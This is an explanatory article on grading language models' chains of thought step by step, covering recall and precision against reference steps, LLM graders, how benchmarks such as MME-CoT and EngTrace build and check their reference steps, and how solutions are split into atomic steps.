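# Grading a model's reasoning step by step: recall and precision against reference steps, with a language model as grader

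## What step-level grading measures, and where it came from

A language model working on a problem in mathematics or science usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing models) only check the final answer against a key. Step-level grading also checks the reasoning. The benchmark's makers list the intermediate results that a correct solution contains. A grader, usually a second language model, then looks for those results in the model's solution and judges whether its steps are sound.

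### Why the final answer is not enough

Step-level grading is worth the extra work only if grading the answer alone misses errors in the reasoning, and it does. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from the very hard question set Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question. Physicists read most of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements about where each solution first went wrong. The answer and reasoning were both right in 130 solutions, and the answer was wrong in 83. The remaining 24 reached the right answer despite a false step, which is roughly one in six of the right answers.

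Most of those 24 errors did little harm. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were later corrected by the model, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the quantity asked for. Only two undermined the argument. In one of these, the question asked how a mute on the bridge of a violin changes a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because an amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity. The frequency also falls, because the mute adds mass, so the solution gets full marks when graded against an answer key.

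How often a flawed solution still reaches the right answer depends heavily on the task. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step of solutions based on a supplied text, marking a step unfaithful if the text did not support it. Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer, compared with 24 out of 107, or 22%, for the physics solutions. Neither rate should be expected from models in general, and GRACE's is especially unrepresentative because its makers picked test solutions on which automatic graders had disagreed. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a figure of 51.8% for invalid solutions with correct answers on olympiad mathematics, but that comes from a 2024 benchmark and so from much weaker models.

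A wrong answer can also hide good work, though there is less evidence for this. Pham and colleagues found solutions in which every step was faithful to the text but the answer was still wrong. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of instructor-tested problems, reports that models have more trouble deriving and maintaining correct intermediate values than finding a plausible line of reasoning. Giving a model one intermediate result could help it nearly as much as a much longer stretch of reasoning with the results left out. A model that fails in this way may have most of a solution, but grading only the final answer gives it a zero, the same score as a model that made no progress.

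The final answer is still useful evidence. A checker that only compared final answers would have caught 83 of the 107 flawed physics solutions without flagging any that had no errors. It would have missed the other 24, and it could not have identified the faulty step in any solution.

### Recall, precision and F1

A *reference step* is an intermediate result or inference that the benchmark lists as part of a correct solution. A *model step* is one unit of the solution after someone, or some program, has cut it up. Two fractions follow:

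- Step recall = reference steps that the solution reaches ÷ reference steps listed
- Step precision = graded model steps judged sound ÷ model steps graded

Recall measures coverage, and precision measures reliability. Either is easy to raise alone. A model that writes one safe, true step and then an answer can have perfect precision, while a model that writes down everything it can think of will match many reference steps. Benchmarks therefore often combine the two into *F1*, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. For example, with precision 1.0 and recall 0.2, F1 is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.6.

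### A worked example

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, built a benchmark of this kind for models that take images as well as text, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader. One of its problems shows two triangles. In the larger, AB is 45 and CB is 15; in the smaller, FE is 3 and the length of DE is unknown. The task is to find DE. The triangles are similar, so their sides are in proportion: 45/DE = 15/3, and DE = 9, which is option D. The benchmark lists five reference steps:

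1. The image shows two triangles, FDE and CAB, with FE = 3, DE = x, CB = 15 and AB = 45.
2. Triangle ABC is similar to triangle DEF.
3. AB/DE = BC/FE.
4. The length of DE is 9, which corresponds to choice D.
5. The correct answer is D.

Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, solved the problem the standard way. It identified the triangles as similar, wrote DE/AB = EF/BC, substituted the numbers, and simplified 3/15 to 1/5 to get 9. The grader split this solution into ten steps and set aside two as background information (the opening remark about using similar triangles and the restatement of the given lengths). It marked the other eight as sound, so precision was 8/8. It also found all five reference steps, so recall was 5/5. The grader accepted Qwen's proportion, which is the reference proportion inverted, because it matches steps by meaning rather than exact wording.

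QVQ-72B, a much larger model trained to reflect on its own work, also answered 9, but by a less direct route. It called the small triangle ADE, identified that the labels did not fit, considered whether the two triangles shared the angle at A, and used Pythagoras' theorem to calculate AC = 30√2, which the solution does not require. Then it wrote the correct proportion and solved it. The grader accepted 18 of 19 graded steps and found four of the five reference steps, giving an F1 of 0.87, compared with 1.0 for Qwen.

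QVQ's solution was marked as missing the second reference step, "Triangle ABC is similar to triangle DEF". Jiang and colleagues don't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the solution repeatedly names the triangle similar to ABC as *ADE*, while the small triangle in the figure is DEF. A strict grader would count that as a false statement about the figure, but a lenient one would accept the step because QVQ went on to use the correct proportions for DEF, DE/AB = DF/AC = EF/BC.

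Step-level grading distinguishes these two solutions, which an answer key cannot do, but the gap in recall depends on one debatable match. MME-CoT has 3,865 reference steps for 837 reasoning questions, an average of between four and five each, so one grading decision on a typical question changes recall by 20 points or more. Reference steps 4 and 5 are both the final answer, so a model that guessed "D: 9" with no working would presumably get credit for two of the five steps.

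### Grading with and without a reference

A grader can work without reference steps. It reads the problem and the solution, and judges whether each step follows from what came before and whether the arithmetic is correct. This saves the work of writing out solutions beforehand, and the method also works on problems that have no worked solution.

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for using a reference anyway. One is that a grader that judges steps on their own merits checks validity but overlooks helpfulness. QVQ's calculation of AC, for example, is correct but useless. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey separates validity (the step contains no error) from utility (the step contributes to reaching the correct answer). In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four given numbers, every correct calculation is valid, but only some help reach 24. MME-CoT rewards helpfulness through recall;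 its precision score accepts any sound step, whether or not it appears in the reference.

The other reason is that the grader may be unable to solve the problem itself, which would make it a poor judge of other solutions. Yeadon and colleagues' results support this for 2026 models. They asked eight graders to say, without a reference, whether each physics solution contained an error. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of clean ones passed, was 0.637 across the eight, where guessing gives 0.5. It ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5, so this is more of a concern for a cheap grader than for the best available.

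When Yeadon and colleagues gave their graders the correct final answer, mean balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. The graders caught far more of the solutions with wrong answers, which they could do by comparing answers. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, where the share flagged changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). A correct final answer does not substitute for reference steps. The graders were not given a full list of steps, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped them catch these errors.

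References also have drawbacks. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) objected in *ReCEval* that they are very slow and expensive for people to write, and that a problem may have several correct chains of reasoning, so a score depends on which ones the benchmark includes. To address the second problem, MME-CoT has annotators list every method they can find and scores recall against the one that fits best. A reference can also be wrong. Of the 99 Humanity's Last Exam questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

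### History before 2025

People began counting content units against a reference list to grade summaries and encyclopedia-style answers, long before language models wrote out their reasoning. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) described a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?". A human assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that one can judge to be either present in an answer or absent, and marked some of them as vital. The list for Reeve had six nuggets, three of them vital (actor, accident, treatment). One system's answer contained two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3.

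The assessors could not measure precision directly because it requires a count of all the facts in an answer, which they found unworkable. For example, it is unclear how many facts are in a fragment saying that someone stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of *Rear Window*. Recall alone was not enough, since a system could score perfectly by returning the entire document collection. Voorhees therefore used length as a crude substitute for precision. Each correct nugget earned an allowance of 100 characters, and answers that exceeded their allowance lost marks. The combined score treated recall as five times as important as precision, partly because the precision figure was so rough.

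The pilot grew into a regular part of TREC, the institute's annual evaluation of search and question-answering systems. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees stated the rule that a match depends on the concept, not the wording. The overview also gave early evidence that human graders can be inconsistent. Thirteen pairs of submissions had identical answers to the open-ended questions, yet in one pair 12 of the 64 questions received different scores.

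Researchers on summarisation met the problem of multiple correct references at about the same time. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau assumed that no text has a single best summary. Their pyramid method collects several human summaries, breaks them into units no bigger than a clause, and weights each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. In their example about the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation of two Libyans has a weight of 4 because all four summaries report it, and the year of the indictment has a weight of 3 because three summaries give it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

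*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) extended grading from facts to inferences. It introduced EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 school science questions for which annotators wrote small proofs, taking about 20 minutes each. Dalvi and colleagues aligned each model's proof with the reference proof and scored its premises, steps and intermediate conclusions by F1. A valid proof could score 100% for premises but 0% for steps if the reference drew a conclusion from three facts at once and the model combined two of them before adding the third. On the easiest version of the task, the automatic comparison passed 35.6% of proofs as perfect, while people reading a sample of 50 passed 58%. Imperfect proofs also contained work that could earn partial credit, since 30 of 100 steps sampled from them were correct and another 13 were nearly correct.

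Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, dropped the requirement that structures match and compared steps by embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. Their "Missing Step" score finds the closest model step for each reference step and reports the worst of these matches. "Redundancy" finds the closest reference step for each model step and again reports the worst match. These scores are roughly recall and precision, but they report the single worst match instead of the share of steps that match. Because they measure similarity and not correctness, a step with one wrong figure can still lie close to the right one. ROSCOE also includes scores that need no reference. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses ROSCOE to rate the reasoning of current models.

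Prasad and colleagues' ReCEval uses no reference steps. It splits steps into units modelled on those of the pyramid method, and checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises and contradicts nothing earlier. It then uses another model to estimate how much each step raises the probability of the solution's final answer. That answer may be wrong, so a step that leads efficiently to a mistake counts as informative. ReCEval did well on errors that researchers had planted in correct proofs, with a correlation of 0.89 for invented facts, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier score. On real model solutions, its correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.36 for school arithmetic and 0.22 for questions about a passage of text.

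In 2025, MME-CoT and similar benchmarks used a language model to do the matching. A language model can recognise an inverted proportion as the same proportion, and it can also divide a response into units to be counted, a tedious job that Voorhees's assessors gave up on. The number of graded steps is the denominator of precision, so the score depends on how GPT-4o divides the solution. It graded eight steps in Qwen's solution and nineteen in QVQ's, and a coarser or finer division would have given both models different fractions.

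## How the reference steps are written and checked

The denominator of recall is the number of steps on the reference list, so the score depends partly on who wrote the list and what they counted as a step.

### What makes a step a reference step

Jiang and colleagues define a reference step as one that "must be done to reach the correct answer". *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025), a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions for reasoning models, uses nearly the same definition, a step that a solver cannot omit.

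Few steps meet this definition literally, because most problems can be solved in more than one way. One THINK-Bench question gives a complex number ω with ω³ = 1 and asks for the possible values of 1/(1+ω) + 1/(1+ω²). Its reference steps include finding a common denominator. But 1 + ω + ω² = 0 for every such ω except 1, so a solver can replace 1+ω with −ω² and 1+ω² with −ω. The sum becomes −ω − ω², which equals 1, without any common denominator. A step is necessary only for a particular *route*, or valid way of solving the problem.

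Whoever writes the reference steps must also decide whether to count information given in the question and whether to count the final answer. A model can easily get credit for either. The benchmarks below make these choices differently, which is one reason their recall scores can't be compared with each other.

### A model drafts and people edit

For MME-CoT, GPT-4o drafted a solution to each question. It received both the question and the correct answer, because Jiang and colleagues found that this gave more accurate solutions than the question alone. Annotators used the draft to write the reference steps, and solved the problem themselves when the draft was poor. They reduced each step to just a conclusion or a description of the relevant part of the image.

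Of the resulting 3,865 steps, 2,667 are inferences (3.2 per question) and 1,198 are image captions (1.4 per question). The final answer counts as an inference. Captions are included because the questions depend on images, and a model that misreads an image has made an error before it starts reasoning.

The annotators also had to list every other way to solve a problem, which may be harder for someone who starts from GPT-4o's solution. Jiang and colleagues describe the human checking as rigorous but give no figures for it, such as how often two annotators working separately would choose the same steps.

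### A model writes the list

THINK-Bench has 13,311 reference steps for 1,375 questions, or 9.7 per question, about twice as many as MME-CoT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a full chain of reasoning for each question, and Li and colleagues then extracted the critical steps, including those of other valid routes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also grades the solutions and is one of the models tested. Li and colleagues removed duplicate and invalid questions before the annotation, but they don't mention any human check of the steps themselves in their account of it.

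The published examples suggest that the lists of reference steps were only lightly pruned. One question gives the molecular mass of cholesterol as 386 and asks for the mass of one molecule. The first reference step is that the molecular mass is 386 g/mol, so a model earns credit for copying the question. Another question asks how much work it takes to charge a 10 µF capacitor to 100 V. The first four reference steps are to recall the formula W = ½CV², convert the capacitance to farads, substitute the values and calculate V². A solver who understands the problem and writes only the formula and 0.05 J has left out three of these steps.

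The steps may also be false. When Li and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these questions, it got 94.25% of the final answers right. Unless it saw the answers while drafting the references, roughly 80 of them would lead to a wrong result. Showing a model the answer helps, as it did for MME-CoT, but doesn't guarantee that the steps are true.

### Code computes the steps along with the problem

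A template avoids some of these errors. It is a short program that draws random numbers, writes a question around them, and calculates the answer and every intermediate value. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a template about a station whose pumps fail at random. The program might draw three pumps in series, with failure rates of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 per 1,000 hours. The station fails when any one of them does, so the rates add up to 1.50 per 1,000 hours and the mean time to failure is 1,000/1.50 = 666.7 hours. It can also draw two pumps in parallel, each lasting 2,000 hours on average. The first failure then comes after 1,000 hours on average and the remaining pump lasts another 2,000, so the mean time to failure is 3,000 hours. The program produces the reference steps for each version, so no one has to copy the numbers by hand.

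*Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) uses 606 templates to build a benchmark of school science problems with images. Eight people wrote the templates, all with a science degree, advanced undergraduate study or olympiad medals. Each template produces at least ten variants, and the program redraws the image to fit the numbers. The contributors could use a language model to turn their Python calculation into written steps, so the code guarantees the values but not the wording or the choice of what to include.

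Contributors then reviewed each other's templates, and a separate quality-control team read the generated steps and answers. If a subject had only one contributor, a reviewer from another subject checked the templates. Azmi and colleagues planted errors to test the attention of the translators who checked the problems in six other languages, but they report no such test for the people who checked the reference steps.

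Domain experts wrote EngTrace's 150 templates by hand from textbooks and engineering handbooks, and each template produces 15 problems. The reference steps are milestones, single computed values that software can search for. A value qualifies if the program computes it, the worked solution states it, and the question does not already give it. Gull and colleagues leave out 0, 1 and 2, which often appear by chance, along with bookkeeping variables and the intermediate states of iterative calculations. Copying the question therefore earns no credit, unlike in THINK-Bench. But a milestone contains only a number, so the reference steps omit the physical reason for a calculation.

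### How EngTrace certifies its templates

A mistake in a template affects every problem that the template generates. Gull and colleagues therefore put each one through three checks.

Software ran every template with 500 random seeds. Each run had to finish without an error, produce the same problem when repeated, and follow the required format. The software also recalculated every printed line of arithmetic from the numbers in it, and people checked the few lines it could not read. All 150 templates passed. The arithmetic check catches calculation errors, but it does not catch a template that consistently applies the wrong formula.

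Three language models then scored each template's code and three of its problems for physical plausibility, mathematical correctness and clarity. In the first round, they passed 126 templates, failed 11 and disagreed on 13. Gull and colleagues checked the models' 45 specific complaints, found 34 justified, and revised the 24 flagged templates. In the second round, 147 templates passed and the models still disagreed on three.

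In the last check, three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed the 30 templates of their branch, mixed with four that contained a planted defect. They knew there were planted defects but not where. Before seeing a template's worked solution, each expert had to solve one of its problems by hand, and a web application then reported whether the expert's answer agreed with the template's to within 1%.

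In the first round, a majority of experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that the language models had passed, or 10.2%. These 15 don't include the three templates that the models still disagreed about. At least one expert rejected each of another seven. Experts could reject a template for an ambiguous question or an implausible scenario as well as for a wrong step, so 10% is not the rate of wrong steps. Experts had written these templates, software had checked their arithmetic and three models had reviewed them, so a list of reference steps that a model writes and nobody reviews probably has more faults.

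All 15 experts rejected all four planted defects in their branch, 60 out of 60 readings. Each branch had one wrong constant (in Coulomb's law, for example, a constant was ten times too large), one wrong unit conversion, one flipped sign and one wrong printed result. The first three kinds of defect carry through to the final answer, where an expert's own solution would usually expose them. The wrong printed result is harder to catch because it changes only one line, but the experts caught it every time. The civil and industrial engineers approved all 60 of their real templates, but they were evidently not approving everything, since they rejected every planted defect.

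After revision, rejected templates went back to the same three experts with a new problem to solve by hand. The second round covered 22 templates. Five were still in dispute at the end of it, and all five passed in the third round. Three short rounds followed for templates that Gull and colleagues had changed for other reasons. In one of these rounds, an expert objected to a problem in which organic compounds were compressed at temperatures above the point where they decompose. After six rounds, all three of each template's experts had approved it.

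This is by far the most thorough checking among the four benchmarks. However, the planted defects were all wrong numbers, so the 60 out of 60 result shows that experts can spot a false step, but not that they would object to a true but unnecessary one.

### Facts instead of steps

A reference can also list the facts that a solution must use, without specifying how to use them. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, built a collection of 112,000 such facts for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For a question about the ideal gas law, one fact is that standard temperature is 0 °C, or 273.15 K.

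Four language models wrote the facts, with no limit on how many they could list for a question. Different models often gave the same fact in different words. Hwang and colleagues therefore converted each fact into an embedding, grouped the facts by similarity, and kept the one closest to the centre of each group. A grader reads a model's solution, extracts the facts that it uses, and compares them with the collection. This gives two scores:

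- Knowledge precision = facts in the solution judged correct ÷ facts in the solution
- Knowledge recall = reference facts that appear in the solution ÷ reference facts listed

Facts make the diagnosis more specific. In one example, a model adds fractions correctly but never simplifies the result, and the missing fact identifies that gap. Facts also depend less than steps do on the order of the work. However, a list of facts can't show that a solver applied the right fact to the wrong quantity.

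Hwang and colleagues also weight each fact by the size of its group, so a fact counts for more if it appears often in the four models' output, as in the pyramid method. But frequency is weak evidence that a fact is necessary, since something may appear in every model's output because it is obvious, or because the models share a mistake.

Many of the reference facts are optional. Hwang and colleagues tested 13 open models, and solutions with correct answers contained only 75.8% to 92.8% of the reference facts, depending on the model. Some of the missing facts may have been implicit, but Hwang and colleagues accept that a correct answer need not use every fact. They also trained models to prefer correct solutions with low knowledge recall, to make the reasoning shorter.

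### What a faulty reference does to the scores

A false reference step can lower both the recall and the precision of a correct solution. Suppose a reference has five steps, one of them false, and a correct solution has eight graded steps, one of which states the true result. The solution can't match the false step, so its recall is 4/5. Jiang and colleagues also instruct the grader to reject any step that contradicts the reference, which lowers the solution's precision to 7/8. Its F1 is then 0.84, while a solution that makes the same mistake as the reference gets 1.0.

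It isn't always obvious when this has happened. One MME-CoT question shows two dishes and asks which is healthier. The reference describes the second dish as chicken. QVQ-72B called it roasted potatoes, and Qwen2-VL-7B called it fried food, possibly pancakes or waffles. Each model missed one of the four reference steps, presumably the one that mentions chicken. Yet when GPT-4o scored precision, it marked QVQ's description of the dish as sound. Either the reference is false or GPT-4o accepted a false description, and someone would have to look at the picture to find out which.

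Optional steps in the reference lower the highest recall that a sensible solution can reach. One EngTrace problem asks for the viscosity of a gas and supplies the formula and every input, including a quantity called the collision integral. Two of the seven reference milestones are values used to look up the collision integral, which the question already gives. A solver who uses the given value and skips the lookup can therefore match at most five of the seven, a recall of 0.71. All seven milestones are correct, which may be why the experts did not object to them.

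A list of reference steps can also be too coarse. The first reference step in MME-CoT's triangle problem contains two triangles and four lengths, and the grader's instructions require every detail to match, so a model that misreads one length gets the same zero for that step as a model that ignores the figure. Coarseness can also raise a weak solution's score. One EngTrace template asks for several results, but its answer line states only the last one, so a model can get the others wrong and still receive full marks for its answer. All three experts approved this template, too. It accounts for most of the disagreements between the automatic answer check and a separate group of expert labels on multi-part answers.

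The most common problem may be a reference that follows only one of several routes. In another EngTrace problem, the task is to find the vorticity (a measure of local spin, ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y) of the velocity field u = −xy, v = x² − 2y² at the point (1.3, 1.1). The reference evaluates the two derivatives there, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. A model first simplified the expression to 3x, then calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its solution is at least as good, but it reached only one of the three milestones, the final value of 3.9.

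Domain experts reviewed a sample of milestones that EngTrace's grader had marked as missing from a solution. In 33 of 96 readings, they judged that the solution's approach did not need the milestone.

MME-CoT lists more routes to allow for alternative solutions, which works only for the routes that annotators think of. Its published solution to one geometry problem joins two points, B and E, and then shows that a quarter of each of the two resulting rectangles is shaded. Another method, which doesn't need that line, subtracts the area of the unshaded parts, 2,500, from the area of one large triangle, 5,000. If the list lacked this second method, a solution that used it would match only the last two of the six reference steps, both of which state the final area.

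The alternative is to let the grader excuse milestones that a solution did not need. Gull and colleagues tested this with 88 false values that no solution had stated, made by multiplying real milestones by 1.37. The grader excused 22 of them as unnecessary, when it should have marked them missing. Gull and colleagues therefore give no credit for excused milestones, and accept that their recall measures how closely a solution follows the reference route. Whether milestones are excused can affect comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 5 states significantly more of the milestones than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when software alone does the matching, but the difference is not significant when milestones the grader marks as unnecessary are left out of the count.

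## How a solution is split into atomic steps

For each problem, many current models produce both a long stretch of reasoning, which the provider may return separately or hide, and an answer for the user. Anyone who grades steps first has to choose which of the two to split into steps.

### Which text to grade

Gull and colleagues switched reasoning on wherever a provider offered it, but EngTrace's checks cover only the answer and ignore any reasoning returned as separate text, so false starts there don't lower a model's score. This may favour models that do most of their work in that separate text. For ten of the eleven models, the software could read between 2.8 and 5.7 calculations per response. Qwen3-235B-2507, the only one without a reasoning setting, had 10.2. It probably does in its answer what the others do beforehand, which gives a grader more to mark wrong.

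Reading only the answer also means that a model scores zero on a problem if it hits the output limit with an empty answer. GLM-5.3 did so 99 times, on 4.4% of its problems.

Jiang and colleagues grade the whole response, which for QVQ-72B includes its hesitations and corrections. In Sci-ρ, Azmi and colleagues set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none", so they didn't have to decide whether to grade such text for that model. The word "solution" therefore refers to rather different texts in these three benchmarks.

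Step-level grading evaluates a solution as a written argument. The written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, whichever text a benchmark grades. Lee and Hockenmaier describe shortcut reasoning, in which a model writes an invalid chain but guesses the right answer directly from the question. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) gives some evidence for such shortcuts. Models answered questions both directly and by working through a correct sequence of sub-questions. In some cases, a model answered correctly when asked directly but could not supply the intermediate facts in the sequence. This evidence is indirect, since a model might use a fact that it fails to state when asked. Still, a right answer doesn't guarantee that the model went through the steps a person would list.

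### Numbered steps, line breaks and keywords

*TRACES* (2026), a study of how to stop a model's reasoning early, found no consensus on what a reasoning step is. The easiest approach is to have the tested model divide its own solution into steps. Azmi and colleagues prompt it to write "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, each on a new line, and the grader counts them. The number of steps, which is the denominator of precision, therefore depends on the model's writing style. The grader accepts a correct part of a reference step as a separate step, so a model that numbers every line of algebra gets more sound steps than one that does the same algebra in a single step.

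Models don't always follow such formatting instructions. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the prompt asked for each step on its own line. Across four models, the share of solutions with fewer than two recognisable steps ranged from 0% to 14.0%, the highest being Mistral's, with 185 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems.

Software can instead cut the text at sentence ends or blank lines. Blank lines work fairly well for long reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted pieces of reasoning by the mental process they express and found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained only one such process. But *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions, found that some solutions used blank lines so often that the pieces were logically incomplete, while others packed several steps into a long paragraph. *Characterizing,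 Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) notes that models also break lines within a single formula, purely for layout.

Keywords can correct some of these cuts. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cuts at blank lines, divides long paragraphs again at sentences next to words such as "therefore", "wait" and "alternatively", and joins any piece shorter than 12 words to the one before. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared a keyword splitter with GPT-5 Mini's division of 545 solutions to hard science questions. It found that 91.5% of the splitter's steps matched, 8.4% were too coarse and fewer than 0.1% were too fine. The agreement is good, but GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the keywords, and the standard was not a human's division.

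The number of segments depends heavily on the keyword list. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), a different list raised the average number of segments in the same solutions from 22.5 to 33.5.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can divide a solution by meaning. For ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct inserted new paragraph breaks into each solution after its line breaks were removed. Li and colleagues use a similar prompt for THINK-Bench. It tells the model to put one distinct reasoning step in each paragraph, keep each formula with the text before it, and ignore whether the solution is correct.

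The resulting steps can still be large. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains models to judge reasoning, splits solutions into chunks that are each meant to serve a single purpose, and a whole integration by parts can be one chunk. A new chunk starts when, for example, the solution moves from finding a variable to checking the answer.

MME-CoT requires atomic steps, meaning one conclusion per step. GPT-4o rewrites the solution as a list and gives each item one of three types:

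- **Logical inference:** exactly one deduction, with a new conclusion. A summary does not count, but settling on the final answer does.
- **Image observation:** something directly visible, with no inference.
- **Background information:** outside knowledge or facts from the question, including any opening analysis. The grader gives no verdict on these.

Under the instructions, no two steps may have the same content, and GPT-4o must reduce a highly repetitive pattern to a single step. The list can have at most 40 steps and must include the step with the final answer. GPT-4o writes down both the premise and the conclusion of each inference. It splits the solution and judges the steps in the same reply, with the reference steps in its context, so its judgment of what is correct could influence how it splits the solution.

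Jiang and colleagues' published examples suggest that GPT-4o follows these rules loosely. One question asks how many of two puppies are sticking out their tongues, and the answer is none. GPT-4o applied the same splitting rules to measure how much of each solution was relevant, and found six steps in Qwen2-VL-7B's solution, eight in its own and eleven in QVQ's. QVQ's list includes two steps concluding that neither puppy has its tongue out and two giving the answer as A, despite the rule against duplication. GPT-4o also labelled types inconsistently, calling the statement that a puppy is not sticking out its tongue an observation in Qwen's solution but an inference in its own.

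*Reasoning Jury* (2026) rejects using a language model to split long solutions because the model may divide the same text differently each time and may alter the wording. Instead, it cuts wherever a sentence ends and a blank line follows. A fixed rule gives the same steps every time, but they may not be the ones a person would choose. *SafeRBench* (2025) had three experts divide 200 reasoning texts and found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B matched the experts' divisions much better than splitters built on BERT, an older and smaller language model.

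### Steps as a graph

A numbered list doesn't show which steps depend on which. In *DAG-MATH*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) ask models to write down these dependencies. Each step has an "edge" (the justification), its "parents" (the numbers of the earlier steps it uses) and a "node" (a single conclusion). The steps form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each conclusion to the steps that use it and never loop back.

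One of their problems asks for how many integers k from −300 to 300 the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. Step 4 has this form:

- Edge: a logarithm needs a positive argument, so x − 1 > 0.
- Parents: Step 1, which states the equation.
- Node: log(x − 1) requires x > 1.

Other steps show that k must be positive and that (x − 1)² = k, so x = 1 ± √k. Only 1 + √k is greater than 1, so every k from 1 to 300 gives one solution, and the answer is 300.

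Zhang and colleagues call a graph logically closed if every node except the final answer has at least one outgoing arrow, meaning that a later step uses it. A solution counts as perfect reasoning if its graph is closed and its answer is right. Suppose a model concludes that every k gives two solutions, abandons this, and then reaches the correct answer, 300. The graph is not closed, because no later step uses the abandoned conclusion. A graph can be closed even if some of its intermediate conclusions are false.

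Zhang and colleagues exclude hidden reasoning from their graphs, but this measure still shows how it affects the visible answer. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 52.4% of answers right without hidden reasoning and 64.0% with it. Its rate of perfect reasoning rose from 17.0% to 35.9%. Hidden reasoning apparently lets the model choose an approach before it writes the answer, although many right answers still contain steps that don't contribute to the result.

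Zhang and colleagues accept that people can divide a step into justification and conclusion in more than one way, but argue that the graph as a whole can still be unique if each step has only one conclusion. To test how much the choice of parser matters, they compared graphs drawn by the tested model with graphs drawn by other reasoning models. Their summary score is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of nodes that must have a use. It varied only from 23.8% to 25.5%.

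This eases the concern about who draws the graph, but changing the step size could have a larger effect. For example, if one node held both the abandoned conclusion about k and the correct one, that node would have an outgoing arrow and the graph would be closed.

### How step size changes precision

Suppose a solution is split into four steps, one of them wrong. Its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. If the same solution is split into ten steps and only one is wrong, its precision is 9/10, or 0.90. With recall at 0.80 in both cases, the finer split raises F1 from 0.77 to 0.85.

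Finer cuts can also lower precision, depending on where they fall. In the example above, the extra cuts all fell in the correct part of the solution. If the wrong step is a long calculation, and the splitter divides it into seven lines that all contain the wrong number, precision falls to 3/10. Recall doesn't have this problem in MME-CoT or Sci-ρ, because the grader looks for each reference step in the whole solution.

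Applying the same splitting rule to every model removes only part of the distortion. If one model writes out each line of algebra and another combines several lines into one, their scores will still have different denominators.

Experiments on reasoning show that step size matters, but they mostly concern training or labelling. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* split 100 solutions both by paragraph and by sentence. Splitting by sentence raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3, but the share of each mental process stayed fairly stable, changing by at most 6.15 percentage points. These labels describe what a step does, however, and a count of errors could be less stable.

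*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained models to drop unhelpful steps, with each step a fixed number of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 83.6% with 150-token steps and 86.5% with 350-token steps. On the 2024 AIME, lengthening steps from 350 to 650 tokens lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 29.0%. In *Segment-Level Attribution*, the finer keyword division gave better training results, so there is probably no single best step size for every kind of text.

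### What fact-checking research found about splitting

Researchers have studied the problem more directly for factual text. FActScore, a metric from 2023, splits a text into short claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports. This share is a form of precision, and its denominator also depends on how the text is split.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several splitting methods and found that FActScore depends on which one is used. It rates the methods by DecompScore, which counts how many of the resulting claims the original text contains. One method had a far higher DecompScore than the others but a lower FActScore than most of them, so a better split can make a text look less accurate. Small changes to the prompt had much less effect. Using fewer worked examples added 1.3 claims on average and changed FActScore by 0.06%.

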